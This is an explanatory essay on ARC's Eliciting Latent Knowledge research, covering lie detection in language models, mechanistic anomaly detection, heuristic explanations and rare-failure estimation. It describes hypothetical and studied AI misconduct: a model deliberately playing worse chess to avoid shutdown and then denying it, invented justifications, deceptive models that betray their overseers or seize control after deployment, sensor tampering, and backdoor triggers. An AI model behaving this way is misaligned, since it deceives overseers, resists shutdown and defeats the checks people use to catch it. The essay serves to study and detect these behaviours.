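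Detecting lies proved harder than preventing them. The researchers measured detectors by AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a random lie a higher score than a random truth, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Showing a model its own statement and asking whether it was false scored 0.82. Confession training with an honesty prompt raised this to 0.88. In the three settings where the detector could also read the model's written reasoning, doing so added only about 0.02 on average. Probes did badly in two early trials, and the researchers dropped them.

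A worst-case standard can rule out methods that work in a real model. In Claude Haiku 3.5, a smaller model, the researchers found an internal feature that tracks the correct answer to a multiple-choice question. A detector built on this feature caught every lie in the setting where the user wants to do harm, and it beat everything else the researchers tried there. ARC would still reject it as a general method, because no theory guarantees that another network will have such a feature.

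These experiments are closer to the hard case than those on film reviews, because the methods had to work without labels. The researchers still knew the answers, yet they had difficulty telling what a model believed. When they had the password model write the user's next message, the imagined user called a wrong solution wrong 77% of the time, but also called a right one wrong 40% of the time.

A method that works two times out of three could be useful to a developer preparing to release a model, because an auditor can ask the same question many times and follow up a single confession. But ARC would see confession training as the first plan its report rejected, which is to train on cases people understand and hope that honesty carries over. Every secret in the five settings can be stated briefly in ordinary language, so none of the experiments requires a model to translate from concepts that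 people don't share, which is where ARC expects the plan to fail. A human simulator isn't hiding an answer it has already put into words, so learning to confess might not change it.

It is also unclear whether models have a general trait of honesty that training can strengthen. *Models don't seem to be dishonest in the way humans are* describes training a model on guesses about whether a text's author was male or female. Some examples ended with a true answer and others with a false one, sometimes right after reasoning that pointed the other way. If dishonesty in models worked as people often imagine it does in humans, training on false answers should have made the model less honest about other things. On 90 questions about subjects censored by the Chinese state, the training changed the model's answers, but the change was the same whether the labels were true or false. However, Wang and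 colleagues found that confession training clearly beat training on unrelated text, so honesty seems to carry over from some kinds of examples and not from others.

### Lies of an unfamiliar kind

A detector is most useful if it catches lies that nobody thought to train it on. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, tested whether detectors can do this, using about 200,000 examples from eight families of models. They first asked a model a question neutrally, to find out what it believed. Then they asked again under pressure and looked for a contradiction. In one case, they told a model that playing chess too well would lead to its permanent shutdown. It chose the worse of two moves and stood by that choice when asked whether it could have done better.

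They trained detectors on half of the types of lie and tested them on the other half. The score rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types used in training but stayed between 0.70 and 0.75 on new types, hardly better than asking the untrained model whether it had lied. More varied training data did not help. The detectors seemed to learn surface features of each setting. Training on a model's false claims that it couldn't draw ASCII art helped them catch deliberately bad chess, since both involve pretending to be unable to do something, but training on factual lies did not help with lies told in a role.

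When GPT-5 reviewed the apparent lies with full information, it changed about a quarter of the labels, and the researchers found even the best labels difficult to trust. Some of the failure may therefore come from statements wrongly labeled as lies. For example, while a model is playing a company spokesman, it may not believe what it said before.

The same experiments are a reason to be careful with a model's written explanations. The researchers gave a model examples in which a star marked the correct answer, then put the star beside a wrong one. When the model followed the star, it often justified its choice with an argument about the subject, without mentioning the star. The rate of this kind of lie rose from 51% to 78% as the models grew from 4 billion to 27 billion parameters, while the rates of some other kinds fell.

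Hopkins and colleagues suggest that the part of the computation that produces the explanation may have no access to the part that detected the star. The model would then be inventing a reason rather than hiding the real one, so training it to confess could not bring the real one out. Someone who examined the network itself might still find the star's influence.

The most encouraging result came from the simplest method, which was to ask the model whether there had been a lie. Qwen3-235B, a much larger model, scored 0.98–0.99 this way, and larger models were generally better at it. If the trend continues, honesty should become easier to check as models improve. But researchers can measure the trend only where they already know which answers are lies. ARC fears that it will reverse once models know things that nobody can check, and no amount of data from checkable cases can rule that out. That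 also means no amount of such data could satisfy ARC, so researchers who want to learn from evidence have good grounds to treat its standard as one approach among several.

### What ARC would do without a solution

ARC thought people should have protection even before the problem was solved. An appendix to its report describes how ARC would build the many reporters in its emergency plan, any one of which could veto an action by reporting tampering.

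The reporters would differ as much as possible. Some would be trained on a small set of extremely carefully labelled cases, and others on harder cases where labelling mistakes were more likely. Each would be trained with a different combination of the report's penalties, such as those for computation time and for working with many predictors. Skilled people would write questions that were easy for anyone who knew what had happened and hard for anyone who had to work it out from the footage. Debate and similar methods would help these people understand as much as possible. ARC would also withhold some of the reporters' training data from the predictor, so that the predictor couldn't reliably infer how much its human judges knew.

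To reduce labelling errors, ARC would also train an AI critic to point out how a confident judge might be wrong. This would leave many cases unlabelled, which ARC thought was acceptable as long as people could still be almost certain about enough cases.

The whole plan depends on the reporters failing in different ways, and the experiments with Alice give a rough idea of when they would. When the researchers only described her outlook, almost half of the probes followed her opinion on companies, so comparing the probes would have revealed a problem. The probes followed her opinion much more uniformly when the prompts stated it outright, so comparing them would have given little warning.

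## How did the search for honest answers lead to explanations of behaviour?

Nobody can tell the direct translator from the human simulator by their answers to checkable questions, so an appendix to ARC's 2021 report suggests asking why a reporter's answers are consistent with one another. By the end of 2022, ARC was working almost entirely on a version of this idea that needed no reporter.

### Same answers, different reasons

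People expect a dropped cup to fall, and they expect a diamond that is in the room after ten minutes to still be there after eleven minutes. A reporter's answers have to match such expectations, or people would notice that something was wrong.

Christiano and colleagues thought the two reporters would give consistent answers for different reasons. To forecast well, the predictor needs some internal link between the diamond's location at one moment and the next. The direct translator's answers are consistent because they expose that link, while the human simulator's are consistent because it searches for a story that would make sense of the footage to a person.

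A "reason", in this sense, is a way of checking that the answers will probably be consistent. The crudest check is to run the whole model on many inputs and look at the results, but there might be a much shorter one. For example, if one neuron represents the diamond being in the room at ten minutes, another represents it being there at eleven, and a large weight connects them, that weight explains why the two answers are consistent.

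Training could then search for a reporter and a reason together and score both. It might favour simple reasons, which would count against the simulator because its reason has to go through the footage and then through human inference. Or it might favour reasons that depend on facts about the predictor rather than the reporter. This might be hard for a bad reporter to cheat, since any trick it used to stay consistent would become part of the reason. But the report doesn't define a reason, and it describes the whole approach as "pretty vague".

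### The diamond, step by step

A year later, Christiano wrote that ARC had "given up on the easy outs" and was trying to define what it means for something to happen for the typical reason. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, which he published in November 2022 about joint work with Mark Xu, sets out the new plan. Mechanistic anomaly detection (MAD) means flagging an input on which a model's usual behaviour arises for an unusual reason. For the SmartVault, it has four steps:

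1. Collect many cases in which the predictor forecasts footage of a safe diamond and people are confident that nobody tampered with anything.
2. Find an explanation, in terms of the predictor's weights, of why it forecasts a safe diamond in these cases.
3. Take a new plan for which the predictor also forecasts footage of a safe diamond.
4. Check whether the same explanation accounts for the new forecast. If it doesn't, reject the plan.

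The forecasts in the trusted cases need explaining because they are so specific. A picture of a diamond is a particular pattern of millions of pixels, several cameras agree on it, and it hardly changes from one frame to the next. ARC wants to know how the predictor's weights produce this pattern. It isn't enough to say that training rewarded the predictor for matching reality, because that is equally true when it correctly forecasts faked footage. In a predictor that simulates physics, the explanation might be that a diamond's atoms keep their arrangement and so go on reflecting light in the same way. ARC hopes for a heuristic explanation, which may rest on reasonable but unproved assumptions, and doesn't expect a proof.

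Now suppose a thief swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames. The footage looks the same, but only because the thief chose an object that reflects light as the diamond did. The usual explanation fails because the atoms in front of the camera did not stay where they were. It would fail even for a perfect copy, since the diamond normally keeps its shape because its atoms settle back after small disturbances, whereas here somebody replaced them all with identical ones.

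This plan avoids the translation problem that defeated ARC's earlier proposals, because nobody has to find the predictor's concept of a diamond or put it into words. Human concepts matter only when people choose the trusted cases. In the comments below the post, Christiano said he was happy to assume that the AI's model of the world was as "mismatched and weird as possible", provided that it gave rise to the appearance of stable diamonds. However, the method answers far fewer questions than a reporter would. People can use it to detect that a forecast came about in an unusual way, but not to find out where the diamond went.

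### Choosing which reasons to trust

A real network probably forecasts a safe diamond for many reasons. Tampering may be one of them even in the trusted cases, because the network may give tampering a small probability. ARC therefore proposed testing each new forecast against every partial explanation that covers nearly all of the trusted behaviour.

In the simplest version, each reason k separately accounts for a share pₖ of the safe-looking forecasts. A set of reasons is "plausibly good" if

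sum of pₖ over the set ≥ (1 − ε) × sum of all pₖ,

where people choose ε to be larger than the share that bad reasons could have in the trusted cases. The detector looks for the plausibly good set that explains the least of the new forecast. If one of these sets fails to explain it, the detector raises an alarm.

Suppose that 90% of the safe-looking forecasts arise because nobody goes near the diamond, 9.9% because a guard scares off a thief, and 0.1% because a camera repeats an old frame. With ε at 0.2%, a plausibly good set of reasons can leave out the camera fault but must include the other two. The detector will then flag a new forecast that depends on the camera fault, but not one that depends on the guard. With ε at 10%, a set could leave out the guard too, and the detector would then flag forecasts in which the guard really does protect the diamond.

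The test works only if an explanation divides into natural parts, like the terms of a sum. If people could include or exclude single cases at will, the result would mean nothing. ARC had no general definition of these parts in 2022.

### From tampering to deception

The same method might catch deceptive alignment. ARC imagines a model that predicts videos but whose goal is to fill the world with as many paperclips as possible. In training, it concludes that it must predict accurately to survive. After deployment, it deliberately gives wrong answers to help a robot rebellion. Its answers in training vary with its beliefs about the videos, while its decision to be honest stays the same, but during the rebellion its answers vary with its strategy. Detecting this change could give people time to shut the model down and retrain it.

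An alarm would not always be enough, because a temporary shutdown might cause a disaster, or nobody might know what the model should have done instead. One reader worried that retraining on flagged cases would select for models that don't set off the alarm. Christiano imagined using a slow, trusted process, such as a very thorough human evaluation, to judge the flagged cases. He hoped that the model would soon stop attempting betrayal. Such a process would make the labels more reliable, but a model could still learn to avoid setting off the alarm.

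In a 2023 podcast interview with Daniel Filan, Xu said he hoped that tampering and deception were more alike than people had thought, because in both the AI stops choosing actions the way it did during training. Filan raised a difficult case in which an AI makes the same plan every day, to behave well until day 50 and then take over. On day 50 it carries out the plan it has always had, so it isn't obvious that anything unusual has happened.

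Xu answered that any explanation of the AI's good behaviour must include the fact that, during training, the day was always before day 50. On day 50 that fact is no longer true, so the explanation fails. But he saw that this rule could flag too much. For example, it would flag an AI trained only on dates before 2024 as soon as 2024 began.

### Deception inside the explanation

Commenters on ARC's post looked for ways the usual explanation could hold while something terrible happened. Vikrant Varma suggested that a model might reason deceptively in the trusted cases too, which would make deceptive reasoning part of the usual explanation. Christiano replied that such a model must ask itself something like "Should I tell the truth or betray them?" and always answer "tell the truth" in the trusted cases. A partial explanation that replaced the question with that fixed answer could still account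 for all the trusted behaviour but not for a lie, so the detector would flag a lie.

This reply works if the model never misbehaved in the trusted cases. A former ARC researcher pointed out in 2025 that a scheming model might already have done small subversive things in training that nobody noticed. Its answer was then not fixed, and an explanation of the trusted cases may have to include some betrayal. Setting ε high enough to exclude the betrayals would help only if they were rarer than the harmless reasons people want to keep. The researcher also thought that a schemer might betray people for its usual reason, since it always does whatever will bring it the most power in the long run.

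Xu also asked how anyone could know that the trusted cases were clean. He suggested comparing a capable AI with a newly initialised one that acts at random. The random AI couldn't hack every sensor, so if its cameras show a diamond, the diamond is there. People could then ask whether the capable AI's cameras show a diamond for the same reason. Xu called the question complicated and said he didn't quite know what was going on.

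Ramana Kumar worried instead that the predictor's version of "the diamond stays put" might only resemble the human one. On an unfamiliar input, the predictor's version could be true even though the diamond was gone. Christiano asked for a concrete example, including what was physically happening to make the diamond look undisturbed, and said he tentatively thought no such case could exist.

Kumar then objected that this made the approach unfalsifiable. A counterexample needs a predictor that "knows" the diamond is unsafe, and ARC seemed to be defining knowledge so that the usual explanation would automatically fail in any such case. Christiano disagreed, saying that researchers could look for sensor-tampering plans that no explanation distinguishes from normal behaviour, without using the word "know". They could also try ARC's algorithm on real networks once it had one. This is a fair answer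 in principle, but it put off the test until then.

### Harmless surprises

The most common objection was that useful AIs have to do new things. If an asteroid is heading for Earth, people want an AI to deflect it by whatever means work, even if it never did anything similar in training. A commenter called Vaniver gave the example of a new cancer drug, which can't cure anyone "for the normal reason" because nothing has cured that cancer before.

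Christiano answered that the patient should appear healthy on camera for the normal reason, that the patient is healthy, but may become healthy for any reason. So the detector has to examine the link between the patient and the camera and ignore how the patient recovered.

Xu divided the problem into two halves. In the easier half, the world doesn't change, and people can inspect anything new. If they have a million trusted cases, a detector that flags every unfamiliar mechanism should raise a false alarm only about once in a million, and people can add harmless mechanisms to the approved list as they find them. In the harder half, the AI must respond to events unlike any in training, and people can't treat everything new as suspect.

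ARC proposed using two sensors for the harder half. Suppose a camera and a scale each detect the diamond in half of the trusted cases, and always the same ones. If the sensors were unrelated, both would detect it in only a quarter of cases. They agree because they respond to the same diamond, and ARC wants to pick out that shared cause.

In his interview with Filan, Xu described an AI that must respond to a robber by pulling levers that cost a dollar each. The first three levers build a wall that stops the robber. The fourth makes the camera show a diamond, and the fifth makes the scale register one. Tampering costs $2 and the wall costs $3, so an AI that considered only the sensors and the price would tamper. Both plans are new, so a simple detector would flag both.

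ARC's improved detector looks for a partial explanation that covers nearly all of the trusted cases and each sensor's reading in the new case. It then checks whether that explanation must also account for both readings occurring together. For the wall, it must, because the explanation has to include the wall to account for either reading and the diamond's effect on both sensors to account for the trusted cases. For the tampering plan, the explanation can include a false camera reading and a false scale reading but leave out their occurring together, because that almost never happened in training. The detector therefore flags the tampering and allows the wall.

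Xu admitted that this sounds absurd, since two sensors that are each on are obviously both on. The proposal depends on a kind of explanation that doesn't have to include every obvious conclusion. Filan objected that an AI's wish to fool both sensors could be a single cause of both readings. Xu replied that the explanation must trace how the AI's action affected each sensor, but said this part was confusing. ARC had already set aside most of the work on this idea until it understood explanations better.

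The former ARC researcher thought the two-sensor idea was clever but listed several ways it could fail:

- An AI might hire people to tamper with the sensors. Half-completing that plan may produce no contradiction between the sensors, so nothing would give it away.
- A robber might attack the cameras while the AI honestly defends them. Leaving out half of the AI's work would then make the cameras disagree, and the detector would flag an AI that had done nothing wrong. ARC accepted this as a weakness and had no solution.
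- Explanations include facts such as the constancy of gravity, and nobody could say what the sensors should show once such a fact was left out.

He expected false alarms to be common, perhaps whenever a robber brought an unfamiliar drill. Others at ARC thought only something much stranger would cause one. Neither side could show that it was right, because there was no algorithm to run.

ARC often worked on an easier problem that avoids arguments about what counts as anomalous. In this problem, people have a slow AI they trust and a fast one they don't, and an anomaly is any case where the fast AI does something the slow one would not. The detector must find these cases without running the slow AI. The former researcher doubted that this helped much. A chess program that searches every line of play may often choose the same move as a neural network that picks moves quickly, but he couldn't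 imagine matching the parts of one calculation to parts of the other.

### Could two mechanisms be impossible to tell apart?

Even a perfect definition of an explanation would be useless if no efficient test could distinguish tampering from normal behaviour. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*, from late 2022, uses prime numbers to explore the possibility that no such test exists.

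The Fermat test checks whether n is prime by picking a random smaller number a and seeing whether n divides aⁿ − a. Every prime passes. Most other numbers soon fail, but a few, called Carmichael numbers, pass for every choice of a. The smallest is 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17. It passes because subtracting 1 from each of these factors gives 2, 10 and 16, which all divide 560, one less than 561. A prime meets the same condition trivially because its only prime factor is itself.

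Someone who knew only the Fermat test might ask an AI for a large prime with some rare extra property and get a Carmichael number, which is composite but can pass the test. Similarly, someone who asks for a plan that leads to footage of happy people might get one that fakes the footage. If no efficient test could distinguish plans that fake the footage from plans that lead to real footage, the predictor itself would in some sense contain no knowledge of which kind it had found.

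Better tests for primes do exist, and Christiano knew of no case in which two clearly different mechanisms were impossible to tell apart. But mathematicians didn't find these tests until the 1970s, and he saw no obvious way to produce one automatically from the Fermat test. He estimated about a 20% chance that some precise version of "all distinct mechanisms are distinguishable" is true and strong enough to rule out tampering.

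The other 80% would cause problems beyond MAD. ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* points out that if no efficient test exists, even perfect labels for every situation couldn't train a reporter to say whether people are safe. Looking inside the network wouldn't help either. ARC would have to rely on some special property of tampering, or on sensors being harder to fool than the task is to do. Christiano thought the plan's main technical risk was instead that ARC might never find the explanations.

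### Experiments with Alice and Bob

ARC's post encouraged other researchers to try anomaly detection on existing models, which offer hard cases of anomaly detection but not of ELK. One suggested test uses backdoors, hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. The defender has to choose a detection method before the attacker plants the trigger, then recognise the trigger when it appears.

EleutherAI ran a related experiment with "quirky" language models. Its researchers trained a model to answer accurately when a prompt began with "Alice:" and to use an unreliable rule of thumb when it began with "Bob:". Bob's method sometimes gave the right answer, so checking for errors wouldn't always identify it. The researchers then tested whether a simple detector could tell Bob's behaviour from Alice's without labels. The detector's average AUROC was 0.95, rising to nearly 0.99 where the model had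 learned the two behaviours most strongly.

The result depended heavily on the model. The first experiments used Mistral 7B, and when EleutherAI trained Llama 3.1 8B in the same way, detection was much worse on everything except arithmetic. Llama had still learned to behave differently for Bob, but its internal activations for the two characters were closer together, and this distance explained most of the difference in how well detection worked. A detector that relies on this distance may be responding to a difference between the prompts without tracking how the model reaches its answer.

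EleutherAI's *Mechanistic anomaly detection research update* describes more mechanistic detectors, which estimate how much each part of a network contributes to an output. None consistently beat detectors that looked only at activations. Scoring a whole batch of inputs together worked better than scoring them one at a time, and gave very good results on many tasks but not all. The team also found it fairly easy to detect images altered to fool a classifier, but didn't test whether an attacker could also fool the detectors.

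Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tried many different detectors and again found that some worked very well on some tasks. These results are useful to anyone who wants an extra alarm on a deployed model, but they provide little evidence about ARC's plan, because none of the detectors used the kind of explanation ARC was looking for. Xu had complained in 2023 that simple methods already did well on such tests, which made it hard to tell whether anyone was making progress on the real problem.

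### On the back burner

Xu told Filan that the most likely outcome was that "we just get nothing". If ARC got anything, he expected it to get a lot, including solutions to both deception and tampering.

In 2025 ARC turned to a more concrete goal, which *Competing with sampling* describes as understanding a network's outputs better than random sampling allows. *A Mike's-Eye View*, from 2026, lists five ingredients of the current plan and marks only MAD as optional. Its author still thinks that MAD, if it worked, would cure both deceptive alignment and reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing what people wanted. He reports that many colleagues remain optimistic, but that work on MAD is "mostly on the back burner" while they study why models perform well. Nobody has turned the idea into a precise mathematical conjecture, and he writes that he "can't even begin to articulate"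 how it would work.

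## What is a heuristic explanation, and what can ARC compute with one?

ARC's plan for anomaly detection depended on heuristic explanations of why a network behaves as it does, but in 2022 ARC could not define such an explanation exactly. Since then, ARC's researchers have looked for rules that these explanations should follow and for useful quantities to calculate with them. The main quantity is an average over all the inputs a network might receive, such as how often it would do something disastrous. By 2026 they could estimate some averages with less computation than random sampling, at least for wide networks with random weights.

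### The presumption of independence

Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, explain the basic idea with twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. Nobody has proved that there are infinitely many of these pairs, but it is easy to estimate how many there are up to a large number N:

1. A random number x up to N is prime with a probability of about 1/ln N, where ln is the natural logarithm.
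2. The number x + 2 is prime with about the same probability.
3. Without any information about how the two facts are related, treat them as unrelated and multiply the probabilities. This gives 1/(ln N)².

Near 10,000, the natural logarithm is about 9.2, so roughly one number in 85 should begin a pair. That gives about one pair between 10,000 and 10,100. There are four, but a miss like this is to be expected by chance when counting something rare.

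Step 3 uses the presumption of independence, which means treating quantities as unrelated until there is an argument that they are related. For example, if x is a prime larger than 2, it is odd, so x + 2 is also odd, which makes x + 2 twice as likely to be prime. Other relationships lower the estimate, but all the known corrections together raise it by about 30%.

A missing argument can also make the estimate completely wrong. The same three steps, applied to x and x + 1, predict that both are prime infinitely often. But one of any two neighbouring numbers is even, so 2 and 3 are the only such pair. There was no indication in the original argument that it might be this wrong, because it can allow for bad luck but not for a link that nobody has noticed.

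| | How it treats what nobody has checked | What could show it to be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Proof | It covers every possible case | Nothing, if every step is valid |
| Heuristic argument | It treats quantities as unrelated unless somebody has found a link | A link that nobody had noticed |
| Random sample | It treats unseen cases as similar to the ones seen | An unlucky sample, or something too rare to appear in it |

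Heuristic arguments are common in mathematics. Christiano, Neyman and Xu guessed that they could find a convincing one for more than 75% of the unsolved problems in number theory listed on Wikipedia, though they warned against taking the figure too seriously. They wanted a heuristic estimator, a program that takes a quantity and a set of arguments about it and returns a best guess. A good estimator would use the sound arguments and ignore any spurious ones.

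ARC listed six properties that the program should have. For example, it should never contradict a proof it has received, and an irrelevant argument should not change its answer. ARC knew of no program with all six. The simplest candidate applies the presumption of independence at every step of a calculation, and it can be badly wrong. For one small circuit with three inputs, it gives a 47% chance that the output is 1, when the true figure is 25%, because it ignores the fact that two parts of the circuit share an input.

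A true argument can also make an estimate worse. Suppose three unknown numbers are each +1 or −1, so the best guess for their sum is 0. If they are +1, −1 and −1, the sum is −1, but a proof that one of them is +1 moves the guess from 0 to 1. Someone who chose which proofs to show could therefore mislead even an ideal estimator. ARC calls this cherry-picking, and would have to make sure that a search for explanations does not favour arguments that lead to reassuring estimates.

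### Why not prove that a network is safe?

A proof would be better than an estimate, but ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* argues that finding one is unrealistic for large networks, because a proof has to bound every interaction between a network's parts, including those that make no difference.

In a network that recognises images, one neuron might detect curves and pass its signal to a later curve detector. Proving that the later neuron will respond to a curve would require showing that no other neuron cancels the signal. A heuristic explanation assumes no such neuron exists unless someone has found one. Researchers who study networks by hand already reason this way.

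ARC tried its approach on a small language-model-style network for which other researchers had proved lower limits on accuracy. ARC's heuristic estimates were much closer to the network's true accuracy than those limits were. But the estimates came without a guarantee, and the network was simple enough for people to analyse by hand.

### Surprise accounting

ARC also needed a way to tell whether one explanation is better than another. Surprise accounting measures how surprising a behaviour still is once somebody has explained it, and adds a charge for the explanation itself:

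total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains.

The surprise of an event with probability p is log₂(1/p) bits, so a fair coin landing heads is 1 bit of surprise and an event with a one-in-eight chance is 3 bits.

ARC's example is a circuit with eight true-or-false inputs, connected by AND, OR and NOT gates. The top and bottom halves use the same inputs, and a final OR gate joins the halves. The circuit outputs TRUE for all 256 possible combinations of inputs. If each output were a coin flip, that result would carry 256 bits of surprise.

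| Explanation so far | Bits for the explanation | Bits that remain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| The NOT gates in the two halves also follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Each AND in one half also matches an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

An OR gate outputs TRUE for three of its four input pairs, so each TRUE now carries only log₂(4/3), or about 0.415 bits, and 256 of them carry 106.25 bits. The explanation adds 1 bit, because the gate could equally have been an AND.

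The pattern of NOT gates adds 15 bits, one for each of the 15 pairs of connections it describes, and hardly changes the total. Matching the seven pairs of AND and OR gates adds another 7 bits. Together, the two patterns mean that the bottom half always gives the opposite of the top half, so one of the two is always true.

This explanation is also a proof, but the best explanation need not be one. If the circuit scrambled its inputs like a cryptographic hash function, the best available explanation might treat the output as random. ARC also accepts a plain list of answers as an explanation if a network has memorised some facts and no other explanation of its answers has a lower total.

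In principle, training could adjust an explanation to lower its total surprise, just as it adjusts a network to lower its errors. This would require exact rules for counting bits in a real network. Later in 2024, ARC described the framework as informal, with many details missing.

### A law for estimators

If a weather forecaster says there is a 50% chance of rain tomorrow but already expects to say 70% this evening, she should say 70% now. The law of iterated expectations is the precise version of this rule in probability theory. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) proposes a similar law for estimates of mathematical quantities, where the new information is a calculation rather than an event.

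One example is estimating the sum of the sixth decimal digits of the square roots of the whole numbers from 101 to 120. Before any calculation, each digit could be anything from 0 to 9, with an average of 4.5, so the estimate is 20 × 4.5 = 90. The square root of 101 begins 10.049875, so its sixth decimal digit is 5 and the estimate becomes 5 + 19 × 4.5 = 90.5. The next digit is 4, which brings the estimate back to 90. Calculating all 20 digits gives the exact sum, 78.

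The law asks that nobody be able to foresee these changes from what the estimator has already received. If G(Y | A) is the estimate of Y given a set of arguments A, and B is a larger set that includes A, then

G(G(Y | B) | A) = G(Y | A).

In the example, A is empty and B contains the calculation for 101. Before anyone does that calculation, the best guess of the later estimate is 90, the same as the current estimate. A related condition requires the estimate's error to be unrelated to the estimator's other guesses. Otherwise, somebody could use those guesses to improve the estimate.

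Neither condition identifies a good estimator, because a program could satisfy them by treating questions about its own future estimates as a special case. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues therefore also tried requiring that errors average out over a known collection of problems. For one fairly simple kind of problem, they showed that finding a linear estimator of this sort is at least as hard as counting the solutions to an arbitrary logic puzzle, which nobody knows how to do quickly. The law is a reasonable requirement, but it did not lead ARC to an estimator.

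### Failures too rare to sample

In the meantime, ARC looked for a task on which better explanations would produce measurably better answers. It chose low probability estimation (LPE), which means estimating how often a model does something too rare to appear in samples.

If a model fails with probability p on each run, the chance of seeing no failures in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers who want to be 95% confident can rule out any p for which this chance is below 5%. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives an upper limit on p of about 3/n. After a thousand runs without a failure, testers can therefore conclude only that the failure rate is probably below 0.3%. To rule out a failure rate of one in a billion, they would need about three billion runs without a failure.

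Failures this rare can still matter. A model that fails once in a billion answers will probably fail about ten times in ten billion. Failures may also become much more common after release, for instance if attackers look for inputs that trigger them or if the model is deceptively aligned.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, suggest choosing a distribution of test inputs so broad that every input the model could receive after release has at least a tiny probability. Researchers would then estimate how often the model causes a catastrophe on inputs from that distribution. To avoid false alarms, they would have to define a catastrophe so strictly that the model could not cause one by accident.

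Knowing a model's structure can greatly reduce the number of samples such estimates need. In an example from ARC, a catastrophe happens only if three conditions all hold, and each holds on one input in a million. If the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is (10⁻⁶)³, or 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating this directly would take about 10¹⁸ samples, while measuring the conditions separately would take about three million. But if the three conditions always occurred together, the true probability would be one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate.

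### The 2024 experiment

Wu and Hilton tested LPE on three small language models, with one, two and four layers. They fed the models eight kinds of random text, such as English words, Python code and strings of hexadecimal characters. They wanted to know how often a model would rank a particular token (a word or part of one) as the most likely to come next.

To find the true probabilities, they ran about 4.3 billion random inputs of each kind through each model. They usually picked 256 tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method was limited to about 65,000 runs of the model, too few for ordinary sampling to find most of these tokens even once.

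They compared two ways of searching for inputs that trigger the rare token with two ways of extrapolating from ordinary runs:

- One search changes the probability of each input token separately, to favour tokens that raise the target's score. It then corrects for the change. If an input is 1,000 times more common in the new sample, for example, it counts for a thousandth as much.
- The other search wanders from one input to another by replacing a token at a time, so it can find combinations of tokens that work together.
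- ARC's method, Quadratic Logit Decomposition, records the model's activations just before it produces an output. It splits each record into two uncorrelated parts, presumes that the parts are independent, and combines every left-hand part with every right-hand part. About 65,000 real records become 4.3 billion artificial ones, and the estimate is the share of these that would produce the target.
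- The simplest method fits a bell curve to the gap between the target's score and the highest score.

Wu and Hilton scored the estimates with a formula in which p is the true probability and q the estimate:

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1.

A perfect estimate scores 0. An estimate ten times too high scores 1.4 and one ten times too low scores 6.7, so the scoring penalizes underestimating a danger more than overestimating it. Naive sampling would nearly always find nothing, so the best single guess for all the tokens of a given kind is used in its place.

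| Average score (lower is better) | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single best guess (naive sampling) | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Bell curve | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| ARC's independence method | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Search, one token at a time | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Search for combinations | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

ARC's method beat naive sampling at every size but lost to both searches. The gap between it and the best search grew from 0.33 with one layer to 0.68 with four. Running it on many more samples helped only up to a point, which suggests that the presumption of independence was itself a problem. Three tiny models are too few to establish a trend, but a gap that grows with size is a bad sign for a method meant for large models.

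Wu and Hilton still prefer methods that do not need a search, because a search can be hopeless. If a model scrambles its input with the hash function SHA-256, nobody can find an input that produces a chosen output, but they can easily estimate the output's probability by treating the scrambled result as random. Searching also leads back to adversarial training, a familiar remedy in which developers find inputs that cause bad behaviour and train the model on them. An estimate based on a model's activations could give developers a new way to make bad behaviour rarer.

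The experiment was much simpler than the danger that motivated it. The input tokens were independent of each other, and the "failure" was a single token that a developer could easily filter out, whereas real failures may involve a long plan.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) identifies weaknesses in both approaches. For the rarest targets, searches often find no triggering input, so their estimates fall to zero. ARC's method tends to overestimate rare events, because uncorrelated parts can still be closely related. For example, a number chosen at random from −1, 0 and 1 is uncorrelated with its square, even though the number determines the square. The paper proposes breaking a rare event into a chain of likelier steps and multiplying their probabilities. For instance, nine steps with a one-in-ten chance each give a probability of one in a billion.

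### The matching sampling principle

ARC's 2025 goal of outdoing random sampling rests on a conjecture called the matching sampling principle (MSP). Under this principle, some mechanistic estimator does at least as well as sampling with the same amount of computation, averaged over random networks of a given design. A mechanistic estimator estimates a network's behaviour from its weights, without ever assuming that unseen cases resemble seen ones.

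ARC uses the Liouville function from number theory as an example. The function is +1 for numbers with an even number of prime factors, counting repeats, and −1 for numbers with an odd number. It is +1 for 10, which is 2 × 5, and −1 for 12, which is 2 × 2 × 3. The task is to estimate the function's average over the numbers up to 2³⁰, or about 1.07 billion.

Suppose somebody checks 1,000 numbers and finds +1 for 520 of them and −1 for 480. The values add up to 40. A sampling estimator divides by the 1,000 numbers checked and gives an average of 0.04. In effect, this assumes that +1 is also slightly more common than −1 among the other billion numbers.

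A mechanistic estimator starts by presuming that +1 and −1 are equally common and that the values at different numbers are unrelated. It adds up the 1,000 known values and guesses zero for every other number. The total is still 40, but dividing by 2³⁰ gives about 4 in 100 million. Mathematicians have proved that the two values are about equally common, so this estimate is much closer to the truth. The 0.04 was mostly luck, because a random sample of 1,000 typically misses by about 0.03.

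The comparison favours the mechanistic estimator because its starting guess was right. If a function of 30 bits gives 1 on all 100 tested inputs, a sampling estimator returns 1. A mechanistic estimator whose starting guess was 0 returns 100/2³⁰, or about one in ten million. If the function is 1 everywhere, this answer is badly wrong and will stay so until somebody supplies an explanation, and ARC believes a short one must exist.

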